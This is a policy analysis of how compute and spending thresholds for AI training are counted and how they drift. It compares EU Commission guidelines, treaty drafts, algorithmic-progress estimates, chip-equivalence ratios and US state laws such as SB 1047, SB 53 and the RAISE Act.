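A finished model usually depends on a good deal of computation besides its main training run. The European Commission generally counts all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities, with a list of exceptions. Erben and colleagues would count computation that directly updates the final weights or produces training material that depends on the model's current state. Aguirre's rule is the widest and counts everything that could have affected the model. He traces this back through earlier AI models to the point where a person significantly changed the material. He does not discuss every stage, so some of his entries below are inferred from this definition.

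| Computation | Commission | Erben and colleagues | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Failed or discarded experiments | Excluded if only people learn from them | Excluded | Excluded if people discard them |
| Samples the model generates for its own training | Count unless public | Count | Count |
| Reusable synthetic data | Counts unless public | Excluded | Counts |
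| Training a separate reward model | Excluded | Excluded in most cases | Counts |
| Training the larger model behind a distilled one | Excluded | Excluded in most cases | Counts |
| Training models that the developer later merges | Counts | Counts, with a shared base counted once | Counts |

DeepSeek's 2.788 million hours exclude its earlier research and its test runs on designs, algorithms and data. Erben and colleagues would also exclude such work because they see it as contributing to the field's general knowledge rather than to one model. The Commission's narrower exemption covers experiments that improve the model "only through lessons learnt by humans". A developer might therefore have to count experiments if AI systems ran them and fed the results into the next training run without a person in between. Under Aguirre's rule, a hundred trials that a program ranks without human judgment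 would apparently all count too.

**Fine-tuning.** All three rules include fine-tuning, which until recently made little difference to the total. DeepSeek-V3's post-training took 5,000 of its 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 0.2%. Erben and colleagues estimate that Meta spent about 3.5×10^23 FLOP fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B on example answers, roughly 1% of its pre-training compute. That is still more than three times the separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training in the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose. But for DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, Erben and colleagues put post-training at about 20% of the compute budget.

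In reinforcement learning, the model generates many attempts at a task, a scoring system rates them, and the developer adjusts the weights to favour the better ones. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, while training on it takes six. If a model writes 100 answers of equal length and the developer trains on the best 10, writing the answers takes 200 units of computation and training takes 60. A rule that counted only the weight updates would therefore miss more than three-quarters of the computation. The Commission also uses the example of keeping 10 samples out of 100, and would count the generation of all 100 because the developer could not have picked the best 10 without the rest.

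The ratio of generation to training compute can be far higher. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, searched through possible continuations before every move. Erben and colleagues estimate that this search took about 5.4×10^13 FLOP per move, and training on the move about 10^11. More than 99% of the computation therefore went into generating the training material. If language models come to learn similarly, the rule on generated samples will affect their totals more than any other rule.

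The Commission excludes the computation used to train reward models, the separate networks that score the attempts. Erben and colleagues would count the computation a helper model uses while it runs, if its output is useful only for the model in training. They would count the computation used to train the helper only when the two models train each other.

Developers also use existing models to generate synthetic training text, which could serve any number of later models. Erben and colleagues would exclude the compute used to generate it, because such a dataset resembles one written by people and nobody can reliably tell from the text which model produced it. They acknowledge that a recital of the AI Act (part of its explanatory preamble) lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count. The Commission follows the recital but exempts data that is publicly accessible. A developer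 could therefore publish a dataset that took a lot of compute to generate and leave that compute out of its total, although its competitors could then use the dataset too.

The three approaches differ most over distillation. Suppose a developer spends 5×10^26 FLOP on training a large model, 10^24 on generating private training data with it, and 5×10^24 on training a small model with that data. The Commission's rule gives the small model a total of 6×10^24, which is below the 10^25 threshold. Aguirre's rule gives about 5.06×10^26, because it includes the large model's training. DeepSeek-V3 learned some of its reasoning from a model in the R1 series, so Aguirre would have to add that model's training to the 3.3×10^24 calculated above.

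The argument for Aguirre's rule is that a small model distilled from a larger one can have abilities that its own training compute would not suggest. Under the Commission's rule, a developer could train one large model and then use it to produce many small, capable ones that all stay below the threshold. But Aguirre's total, which includes the larger model's training compute, is often impossible to calculate. A company that trains on the outputs of a competitor's closed model does not know how much compute went into that model. The total is also just as large for a distilled model that has learned very little from its parent as for one that is nearly as capable as its parent.

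Under a treaty that already limits or registers large models, it would probably be enough to count the operations used to generate a distilled model's training data and to record which larger model produced the data. Inspectors could then examine distilled models directly. If the treaty does not cover the larger model, inspectors can learn little about its size from its name, and under a strict limit they might have to assume a high figure.

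**Merged models.** Developers sometimes combine the weights of several models into one. Suppose three specialised versions each add 10^24 FLOP to the same base model, which took 5×10^24 FLOP to train. Adding the three models' totals gives 1.8×10^25 FLOP, but this counts the base model three times. Erben and colleagues would count it once, which gives 8×10^24 FLOP, the amount of computation that took place.

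They are more lenient where a developer combines several finished models into a mixture of experts. If ten models were each trained with 10^25 FLOP, they would count the mixture as 10^25 rather than 10^26. They argue that combining abilities does not necessarily create new ones, but concede that a developer could hide compute by joining one large model to many slightly smaller ones. The Commission's guidelines would count the compute used to train all the weights that the developer reuses. That rule is safer for a hard limit. It also prevents a developer from evading the limit by splitting one forbidden run into many small ones, provided that the developer's records are truthful.

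### The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, once its cumulative training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. Such a model carries extra duties, including risk assessment, incident reporting and cybersecurity. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the developer estimates the total before the main pre-training run begins. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, state the figure to two significant digits and explain how it made the estimate. If the estimate is below the threshold, the developer must track the total during training and for as long as the model is in use, because later fine-tuning adds to it. A developer can argue that its model is less capable than expected from its compute, but must supply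 the evidence.

A lower threshold helps to decide which models are general-purpose. The Commission's indicative criterion is more than 10^23 FLOP of training compute and an ability to generate language or to turn text into images or video. For this purpose the developer counts only the computation that directly updates the weights, so the same model can have two different totals under the same law. A model that only forecasts the weather falls outside these rules however much compute it takes. A treaty that banned all runs above a certain size would need an explicit exception to allow such a model.

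The guidelines allow developers a margin of error of 30% around the reported estimate. A developer who reports 9×10^24 FLOP in good faith may actually have used 1.17×10^25. Only a report of less than about 7.7×10^24 rules out a total above the 10^25 threshold. The margin is narrower than the average gap between the two counting methods, so a developer's choice of method may determine whether a model exceeds the threshold. This is tolerable for a monitoring threshold, since a model just above 10^25 is hardly more dangerous than one just below. A treaty with a ban could require the estimate plus its margin to stay under the limit. With a limit of 10^24, developers would have to plan for no more than about 7.7×10^23.

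If the original developer trains a model further, the Commission treats the result as the same model and adds the new compute to its total. If another company modifies the model, that company takes on a provider's duties for the modified version if, as a rough test, the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. A company that used 5×10^24 FLOP to modify a model trained with 3×10^25 FLOP would be below that threshold, even though it used more compute than DeepSeek did to train all of V3.

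The one-third test keeps ordinary business customers from being legally treated as AI developers, but compute is a poor guide to how much a modification changes a model. Erben and colleagues cite an experiment in which further training on good synthetic data raised a small model's score on a set of mathematics problems from 45% to 68%, using about 2% of the original compute. A treaty concerned with dangerous abilities could not safely ignore modifications of that size. It could at least count all the compute, original and added, toward the modified model's total, whoever performs the last step.

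Erben and colleagues suggest raising the main threshold to 10^26 FLOP because they expect a threshold of 10^25 to cover many older models that probably pose no systemic risk and to overwhelm the regulator. They also suggest letting developers leave minor operations out of the count if these together make up less than 20% of a model's training compute, unless the regulator asks for them. The study is advice from outside experts, and the Commission did not adopt either suggestion in its guidelines.

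The threshold appears to remain in force after the 2026 amendments. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains that the amending regulation of 27 July postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems but did not suspend or defer existing obligations for general-purpose models. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict market access and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* dates the guidelines on general-purpose models to 18 July 2026, possibly in error, since DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) records their adoption on 18 July 2025.

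### Converting chips into H100-equivalents

Limits on chips require a different calculation. The usual way to express a mixed stock in H100-equivalents is to divide each chip's peak speed by that of the H100 and add up the results. In its worked examples, the European Commission uses 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second for Nvidia's A100 and 989 trillion for its successor, the H100. An A100 therefore counts as about 0.3 H100-equivalents, and a data centre with 10,000 of each chip has about 13,000 H100-equivalents.

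That ratio holds only for 16-bit training. Using 8-bit floating-point numbers doubles the H100's speed but does not speed up the A100, which has no hardware for 8-bit floating-point arithmetic. In an 8-bit run, the A100 therefore counts as about 0.15 H100s, and the same data centre has 11,500 H100-equivalents. Total processing performance gives the higher, 16-bit ratio because the score weights each operation in proportion to the length of the numbers used.

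Memory speed can change the ratio even more. Nvidia designed the H20 for sale in China under US export controls. It performs about 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it counts as 0.15 H100s by peak speed, but it reads from its memory about 20% faster than an H100. When a language model generates text, the chip has to fetch the active weights from memory repeatedly, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. An H20 can therefore match or slightly outperform an H100 at this work. Reinforcement learning involves a lot of text generation, so a stock of H20s might contribute much more to training than its official count suggests. A country limit based on peak speed would let a state hold six or seven H20s in place of each H100.

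The connections between chips also matter. An H800 counts as one H100 by peak speed, but its slower connections should make it less useful in a large cluster. DeepSeek's engineers reduced this disadvantage by programming the chips to exchange nearly all their data while calculating, so an H800's usefulness depends partly on how well engineers program it.

A treaty would have to settle on one ratio, even though no single ratio can be right for every use. Total processing performance is easy to calculate from a manufacturer's specifications and difficult to dispute, but states could respond by buying chips that score low but work well. A stricter option would be to test each chip on a few standard tasks, such as 16-bit training, 8-bit training and text generation, and use the highest ratio. The H20 would then count as roughly 1.2 H100s. This would overstate its pre-training performance but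 remove the incentive to stockpile H20s.

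## Whether a fixed compute figure keeps its meaning

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent for numerical limits, capped underground nuclear tests by the United States and the Soviet Union at 150 kilotons. Kilotons and operations are both fixed units, but developers keep finding ways to build better models with the same number of operations, so a limit of 10^24 FLOP allows more capable models every year.

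The argument for a FLOP limit has three premises:

- Dangerous abilities require a large amount of training compute.
- Developers and inspectors can know the amount before a run begins.
- The amount needed for a given ability changes slowly enough for the parties to revise the limit in time.

### Compute as a stand-in for danger

When a developer uses more training compute, the model's loss (a measure of its prediction errors) usually falls predictably, and models with lower loss tend to be more capable and therefore riskier. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, point out that none of these correlations is perfect. Larger models have done worse than smaller ones at some tasks, and an ability can appear suddenly while the loss falls smoothly. The harm a capable model does also depends on who wants to misuse it and how well society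 can defend itself. Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk, but still consider it the best measure for a first check, partly because it is hard to evade. A company can train a model to do badly on a particular test, but unless it finds better methods, it can't cut the training compute without making the model worse.

The usual statement of the opposing case is Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes rapidly, and that governments relying on it overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities will appear at which scale. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) makes a similar objection and cites Pixelfly, a training method that maintains image recognition performance with less computation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI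 progress* points out that OpenAI's 2025 language model gpt-oss-20b does much better than its 2020 model GPT-3 on a broad test of academic knowledge, although both took the same amount of training compute.

The first premise therefore holds only for the methods of a given year, and better for general-purpose models than for specialised ones. Heim and Koessler report that AI tools for biology generally need about a hundredth as much compute as general-purpose models. President Biden's executive order set a separate reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Heim and Koessler are unsure whether such a threshold makes sense, because researchers have not established scaling laws for these tools and data quality matters much more for them.

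The second premise is less disputed, since developers have to plan their runs in advance. But they cannot tell from the planned total which abilities the model will have. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and colleagues wrote their draft, explains why in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. Scaling laws predict loss, which means little until someone connects it to real tasks, and they assume that algorithms and data quality stay the same.

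### How fast the required compute falls

Researchers call the decline in the compute needed to reach a given ability "algorithmic progress", although better data may account for most of it. If a new method needs 10^24 FLOP to reach an ability that used to take 3×10^24, it has made training three times as efficient. The new run then has an "effective compute" of 3×10^24 FLOP relative to the old method.

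In the most widely cited estimate, Ho and colleagues (2024) found that the pre-training compute needed for a given level of performance fell threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. A 2025 study by Ho and colleagues used a statistical model of compute, capability and time and found a sixfold fall a year. Two other methods in that study gave tenfold and twentyfold.

In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher, who also worked on the draft agreement, instead measured how quickly the compute needed to match an existing result falls after someone first achieves it. He combined estimates of training compute with scores on an index of ten benchmarks. For each level of capability, he fitted a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them. The median fall was sixteenfold a year, and an average weighted towards the levels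 he trusted most was nearly sixtyfold.

| Estimate | Annual fall in required compute | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold (1.5 to 64) | Pre-training, 2012–2023 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold (2 to 50) | Mostly pre-training, across several model families |
| Aaron Scher | 16-fold or 60-fold | Catching up with known results, including post-training, 2023–2025 |
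| Epoch AI newsletter | 10-fold (2 to 50) | Its author's best guess for all training, including post-training |

The ranges are very wide. Few developers publish their training compute, benchmarks go out of date quickly, and developers increasingly tune their models to do well on them. The Epoch AI article, written by a contributor to some of these studies, acknowledges that one of them wrongly assumed all laboratories had equally good methods at the same time. Correcting this might make the estimated growth as much as nine times slower. Some other estimates are close to the original figure. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes Dario Amodei's guess of about fourfold a year and a study of open models by Gundlach and colleagues that found about threefold after removing the effect of cheaper hardware.

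The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah criticized Scher's method in the comments on the post. Its estimates of the annual fall in training compute ranged from twofold to almost 30,000-fold across levels of capability, which Shah took as a sign that the method was unreliable. He also noted that later models use more computation when they answer questions, so a fall in training compute overstates the fall in total cost. Scher replied that he had little confidence in any particular number. He expected a twentyfold fall over the following year, with an 80% chance that it would be between twofold and 200-fold. Shah agreed that threefold was too low an estimate for catching up to existing capabilities, and his forecast for one benchmark score implied a fall of about thirteenfold between September 2025 and September 2026.

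For an agreement with a low limit, the catch-up rate seems the right one to use at first. A ban at 10^24 FLOP would put new models well below what others have already achieved, and developers could still learn from the larger models that remain in use, especially through distillation. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early distilled model, which kept 97% of the larger model's performance with about 3% of its training compute. But distillation cannot produce a model better than the best one available to copy. Once models trained under the limit matched the old frontier, further progress would depend on new methods and data, and would probably be slower.

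The limit might also slow progress directly. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which Epoch AI discusses, compares the Transformer with an older network design, the LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3×10^16. If the trend continued, it would be more than 20,000 times as efficient at 10^23. If this is right, much of the measured progress came from larger runs making fuller use of a few inventions, and a cap would end that source of improvement. But the evidence is thin, because the study extrapolates across five powers of ten. Epoch AI also observes that models recently improved for about a year without much growth in training compute, probably because of better data.

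Automated research could have the opposite effect. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* warns that if AI systems improve their own software quickly enough, initially adequate rules could soon become insufficient. The Epoch AI author thinks a shortage of compute would probably prevent the most extreme outcomes, but gives a roughly 15% chance of software progress of five orders of magnitude in a single year once AI systems do the research. A committee could not revise a limit quickly enough to keep up with such progress.

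### What a limit of 10^24 comes to permit

The drift of a fixed limit follows from the annual rate:

equivalent compute at the start = limit × (annual rate)^years

If training efficiency improves threefold a year, a run of 10^24 FLOP can achieve after four years what took 8.1×10^25 FLOP at the start. If it improves sixteenfold a year, the same run can achieve after two years what took 2.56×10^26 FLOP. The last column below shows how long a developer would need to match a run of 5×10^26 FLOP, the estimated training compute of Grok 4.

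| Annual rate | Equivalent after one year | Equivalent after two years | Time to match 5×10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3×10^24 | 9×10^24 | 5.7 years |
| 6-fold | 6×10^24 | 3.6×10^25 | 3.5 years |
| 16-fold | 1.6×10^25 | 2.56×10^26 | 2.2 years |
| 60-fold | 6×10^25 | 3.6×10^27 | 1.5 years |

The two-year figure at sixtyfold is too high to take literally, because it goes well beyond any run that others could catch up with. The times in the last column are more useful. At threefold a year, an annual review could keep the limit fairly close to its original meaning. At sixteenfold, the limit would be sixteen times looser by the first annual review, so the third premise would fail unless the parties could act within months.

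An average rate of progress also doesn't show sudden changes. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone reduced the required computation by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress at a threefold annual rate. They worry especially about future inventions that make much better use of fine-tuning or inference, because these might come with little warning.

### Computation after the main run

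A developer can improve a model considerably without a larger initial training run. According to estimates collected by Epoch AI, individual post-training techniques have usually improved models as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would. Early reasoning models brought a roughly tenfold gain on difficult science and mathematics tests. If a limit counts post-training only by its FLOP, post-training will add little to the total, even though it may greatly improve the model's ability.

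The user can also let a finished model compute for longer. In figures cited by a reader of Scher's post, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 50 on the benchmark index with reasoning on and 41 without it. This gain does not increase the model's training compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) surveys the existing rules based on training compute and finds that none attaches an obligation to inference. It lists four ways for a developer to reach frontier abilities while staying below a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using more compute for inference, which is the only one that requires no further training.

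Heim and Koessler's 2024 advice to count only pre-training compute looks dated now that reasoning models need much more post-training. Their suggestion that regulators could set the threshold about ten times lower, to allow for future improvements after pre-training, holds up better. The same margin would suit a treaty, though it would not protect against an operator with enough chips to keep increasing inference compute.

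Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a training limit works only if it comes before someone has trained a model that can do catastrophic harm when run. After that, an agreement must also control inference, which would require more invasive measures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that inspectors may find it harder to tell training from inference as the two become more alike.

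### A first filter or a final rule

Hooker and her critics disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they have different uses of compute in mind. Hooker concludes that compute thresholds, as governments have implemented them, are shortsighted and will probably fail to reduce risk. Heim and Koessler reply that she misrepresents how the laws use them. They think regulators should use a threshold to select models for closer scrutiny, then use tests and risk assessments to decide what the developer must do. The EU's AI Act broadly follows this approach, since developers can contest its presumption that a model above the threshold poses systemic risk.

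Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy primer based on Hooker's essay, suggests thresholds that change over time, additional criteria and clearer rules for counting FLOP. Cohere, which employed Hooker at the time, is an AI developer and so had a commercial interest in the outcome. Its suggestions are still quite close to Heim and Koessler's recommendations.

The case for using compute as a first filter does not justify a treaty that bans training above a fixed figure. Heim and Koessler say that compute alone should generally not determine the final safety measures, and that stricter requirements call for higher thresholds. A ban at 10^24 FLOP combines the strictest possible requirement with a low threshold. MIRI answers that testing after a filter comes too late if the model is already dangerous when testers receive it. This is a good reason to stop some runs before they begin, but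 compute would be no more accurate as a measure of danger, so a ban would also prevent the training of many harmless models.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 and 81 will exceed 10^26. A regulator that keeps a threshold fixed will have more models to examine each year. Lowering the threshold to account for algorithmic progress adds to this workload, while raising it lets more capable models escape scrutiny. Falling compute prices make this worse, because more developers can afford runs of a given size. Under a ban on runs above the threshold, the regulator must choose between allowing more capable models and forbidding projects that increasingly small organisations could afford.

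### Starting low

MIRI's main reason for starting as low as 10^24 FLOP is uncertainty about where danger begins. It also argues that current models may already be close to some dangerous abilities, since companies have said they cannot rule out that their models give novices substantial help with biological or chemical weapons. Finally, MIRI expected one to two years to pass before an agreement took effect, by which time models trained with that much compute would be more capable.

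MIRI admits that its limit of 10^24 FLOP is a gamble. MIRI assumes that this is not enough compute to train a superintelligence with the methods and data that exist when the agreement begins, and that 10^22 FLOP, the level at which monitoring starts, is not enough even with methods that people develop illegally afterwards. A higher limit would be easier to enforce because violations would be easier to detect, but MIRI gave this little weight. It also accepts that an unnecessarily low limit would sacrifice a great deal of value.

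Setting a low initial limit delays the effects of the drift but does not stop it. If an agreement with a limit of 10^24 took two years to negotiate and progress was sixteenfold a year, almost all of the original margin below Grok 4 would be gone by the time the agreement took effect.

### Reducing the limit on a schedule

To hold capability steady, the parties would have to divide the limit by the annual rate every year. At a threefold rate, a limit of 10^24 would fall to about 1.2×10^22 after four years. At a sixteenfold rate, it would fall to about 3.9×10^21 after two years, below the present monitoring level.

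Each reduction would affect smaller projects. MIRI estimates that a run of 10^24 FLOP costs about $1 million. The other costs below are scaled down from that figure, and the times are calculated for 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation.

| Limit | Cost of the largest legal run | Time on 16 H100s | Who would lose most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | $1 million | 2 years | Frontier and near-frontier developers |
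| 10^23 FLOP | $100,000 | 73 days | Smaller AI companies and well-funded laboratories |
| 10^22 FLOP | $10,000 | 7 days | University groups and small firms |
| 10^21 FLOP | $1,000 | 18 hours | Students and hobbyists |

People who only use AI would keep the existing models but would not get better ones. As the limit fell, they would also miss out on more of the specialised tools that universities and small firms might have built. A limit of 10^23 FLOP would already rule out any new model that meets the European Commission's indicative compute criterion for general-purpose AI. Exemptions for medicine and other safe uses could reduce the loss, but small organisations would then have to apply for permission.

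A schedule for lowering the limit also has to assume a rate of algorithmic progress. If the parties lowered the limit threefold a year while the real rate was sixteenfold, the limit would become about five times looser every year. If they overestimated the rate, they would needlessly prohibit ordinary research within a few years. Heim and Koessler add that the limit may need to fall more slowly than algorithms improve, because society can learn to defend itself against models of a given capability.

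A threshold can be set to adjust automatically, for example by staying at a tenth of the largest training run to date. This could work for thresholds that trigger monitoring in an open market. It makes little sense for a ban, because the ban determines how large the largest legal run can be.

### Letting a technical body revise the figure

Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest regularly convening an expert panel to revise the limits. They point to the AI Act, which lets the Commission update the Act's threshold through delegated acts without full parliamentary approval. Heim and Koessler recommend a review at least every couple of months, and more often if progress accelerates.

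The draft by Scher and colleagues has a faster procedure. The director-general of its technical body could change the FLOP thresholds at once if delay posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council would initially consist of the United States and China, each with a veto, so either government could restore the old figure within a month if it wanted to continue training.

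A better default would be a modest scheduled reduction in the limit that takes effect unless both governments agree to suspend it. A veto by either government would then keep the limit falling instead of freezing it. The technical body could focus on correcting the schedule, using what it learned from the runs it monitors. However, one government could also insist on reductions that had become unnecessary.

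### Restricting research and testing models

Scher and colleagues would also restrict research that makes training more efficient. If efficiency tripled every year, then after a little over three years one H100 could do in a year the training that now takes 16 H100s two years. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider certainly undesirable and perhaps impossible.

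The draft would require every run above 10^22 FLOP to use only techniques on an approved list, and an unfamiliar method would be evidence of illegal research. The drafters think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, so the burden would fall on a small group, but restricting what scientists may study is a serious drawback even if few are affected. The list would also not cover runs below 10^22 FLOP. If better data drives most progress, as Epoch AI's article suggests, inspectors would have to distinguish forbidden improvements from ordinary work on datasets. The draft's definition of frontier methods covers data but excludes techniques that leave a model's parameters unchanged, such as prompting.

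Capability tests could catch some of what these rules miss because they measure the model itself, including gains from data, post-training and longer reasoning. But the tests remain unreliable, and developers can game them. Heim and Koessler also advise regulators against using effective compute, which adjusts FLOP for better methods, because researchers have not agreed on how to measure it and calculating it may require trade secrets.

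Tests would be more useful for adjusting a FLOP limit than for replacing it. If the technical body gave the same private tests every few months to new models trained with about 10^23 FLOP, rising scores would show roughly how fast the limit was losing its meaning. The body would have to replace the tests regularly as scores neared the maximum, and developers would have a reason to hide their best methods from the testers.

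## Limits set in money

A developer that has reached a FLOP limit can still buy better data or hire more researchers to find better training methods. A spending limit would restrict both, because it caps a developer's total spending on AI research and training.

### What a spending limit would restrict

Sastry and colleagues describe data, algorithms and compute as the three technical inputs to AI, and add that all three require skilled people to produce them. Compute is the most visible expense, but the others are costly too. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that the market for data labelling, in which people prepare examples or grade a model's answers, was worth $5 billion in 2023.

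Under a spending limit, a developer could choose among these inputs. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, $100 million buys about 7×10^25 FLOP. The same money would pay 100 researchers $1 million each. A developer that expects more from new ideas than from a bigger run could hire the researchers, while a rival rents the chips. Economists usually favour limiting a total over limiting its parts because each company can then give up whatever it values least.

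A spending limit would also settle some disputes about what counts as training. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, published a paper arguing that rules for frontier AI should apply to developers rather than to individual models. One question it raises is whether a developer should count the same stretch of training twice if a run fails and restarts from an earlier point. Under a spending limit, both attempts would count as expenses, and so would generating synthetic data. But if models one day learn continuously while they serve customers, someone will still have to divide the costs between training and service.

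The Carnegie paper also discusses o1-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024. It beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although its training almost certainly took less than 10^26 operations. A limit on each training run would probably not have covered it, but a limit on the whole research budget would have covered the work that made such a small model possible.

### Dollar tests in American state law

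No AI law appears to cap spending, and the main treaty drafts set their limits in operations or chips. But several American states have used monetary thresholds to decide which developers or models to regulate. A company above the threshold takes on duties such as publishing a safety framework, and can still spend any amount.

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. Under the bill's text, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), developers would have had to calculate the cost from average market prices for cloud computing at the start of training. The thresholds for fine-tuning a covered model would have been lower, at 3×10^25 operations and $10 million.

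An earlier draft of the bill had no cost test. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and models with capabilities similar to what that much compute would have produced in 2024. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, the blogger thezvi considered the change a severe weakening, since a model now had to exceed both the compute and cost thresholds. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, a training run of 10^26 operations would cost about $140 million with 16-bit numbers and about $70 million with 8-bit numbers, so the bill would have covered only the 16-bit run.

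New York began with a similar test. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025 (New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025)), defined "compute cost" as the cost of the final training run at average published cloud prices in the United States. A model counted as a frontier model if its training used more than 10^26 operations and its compute cost exceeded $100 million. A model distilled from a frontier model also counted if its compute cost exceeded $5 million. The main duties applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing for frontier models.

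None of these cost tests will take effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing changes with the legislature, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amending bill, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the earlier text. From 1 January 2027, a frontier model will be a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, whatever the cost. A "large frontier developer" will be a developer of such models that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. California uses the same revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

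California adopted the test in SB 53, which became law in September 2025. Analysts for the California Assembly said that an early version added a $100 million revenue threshold to spare smaller start-ups. The legislature later raised it to $500 million, one of several changes the analysts attribute to opponents' concerns. Illinois uses the same figure in SB 315, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and the Illinois General Assembly's text also counts affiliates' revenue.

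Revenue is easier to establish than the cost of a training run, because a company knows last year's figure before it starts training. But revenue is a poor measure of spending on AI. A start-up that raised $5 billion from investors and sold nothing would fall below the revenue test, however large its models. A retailer with $600 million in sales would pass it with a single model trained using more than 10^26 operations. Such misclassifications do limited harm in a law about paperwork, especially since smaller frontier developers still have to publish basic reports under SB 53, but they would make a revenue test useless for a treaty that restricts training.

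Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026), a set of proposals for governments, comes closer to measuring spending on AI. It would regulate developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The revenue figure would rise with inflation. An earlier Anthropic post, *The need for transparency in frontier AI*, gave research or capital spending of about $1 billion a year as one possible threshold. A cap of $1 billion a year would be generous. A developer that spent it all on H100s rented at $2 an hour would get about 7×10^26 FLOP, more than the estimate for Grok 4's training.

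### Four measures of cost

DeepSeek's technical report on V3 gives a training cost of $5.576 million. This is 2.788 million chip-hours multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. It excludes earlier research, though some press coverage treated it as the cost of developing the model. It is one of several defensible figures for what V3 cost.

| Measure | What it counts | DeepSeek-V3 |
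|---|---|---|
| Cloud rental price | Chip-hours at the market rent, whoever owns the chips | $5.6 million |
| Depreciation | The share of the chips' purchase price that the run uses up | About $2.5 million |
| Cash spent in the year | Everything the developer pays for during the year | From under $1 million to $64 million, before pay |
| Full research programme | The final run, experiments, staff and data | About $47 million, on assumed figures |

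The second and third estimates assume that DeepSeek paid about $31,000 per chip, the price of an H100 in 2025. It trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which would have cost $64 million at that price. If the chips last four years, they lose $16 million in value each year. The run used them for about 57 days, so its share of that loss is $2.5 million. This is less than half the rental figure, mainly because a cloud company's rent also covers buildings, power, idle hours and profit.

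On a cash basis, the same run costs $64 million if DeepSeek bought the chips that year. If it bought them a year earlier, only running expenses count. Electricity would come to about $400,000, assuming 10 cents per kilowatt-hour and 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling.

The last figure is purely illustrative, because the V3 report gives no research budget. It includes about $11 million for experiments, assuming they took twice as many chip-hours as the final run at the same rental price, and $30 million for salaries, assuming 150 people earned $200,000 each for a year. A larger team or several years of preparation would make the total far higher.

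A limit of $10 million would therefore permit V3 under the first two measures and prohibit it under the fourth. Under the third, the result would depend on the date of a purchase. The original RAISE Act applied the first measure to the final run only. Even so, a small change in the price of a chip-hour could determine whether a model exceeded the limit. A distilled model that took as many chip-hours as V3 would have exceeded the act's $5 million test at $2 an hour, but not at $1.75.

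For a treaty, the first measure is the hardest to manipulate, but only the fourth gives the broad coverage that would be the reason to choose a spending limit. A reasonable compromise would be to count the whole programme but value all computing at the rental price, even on chips the developer owns. The developer's actual payments would then matter only for staff and data.

### Accounting problems

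A developer that buys its chips from a company in the same group at half the market price can buy twice as many within a limit measured by cash spending or depreciation. Google has a natural advantage of this kind because it trains on chips of its own design and does not pay Nvidia's profit margin. Tax authorities face a similar problem when companies in one group trade with each other, and usually require them to calculate the price that unrelated companies would have agreed. A treaty could require the same calculation for chips.

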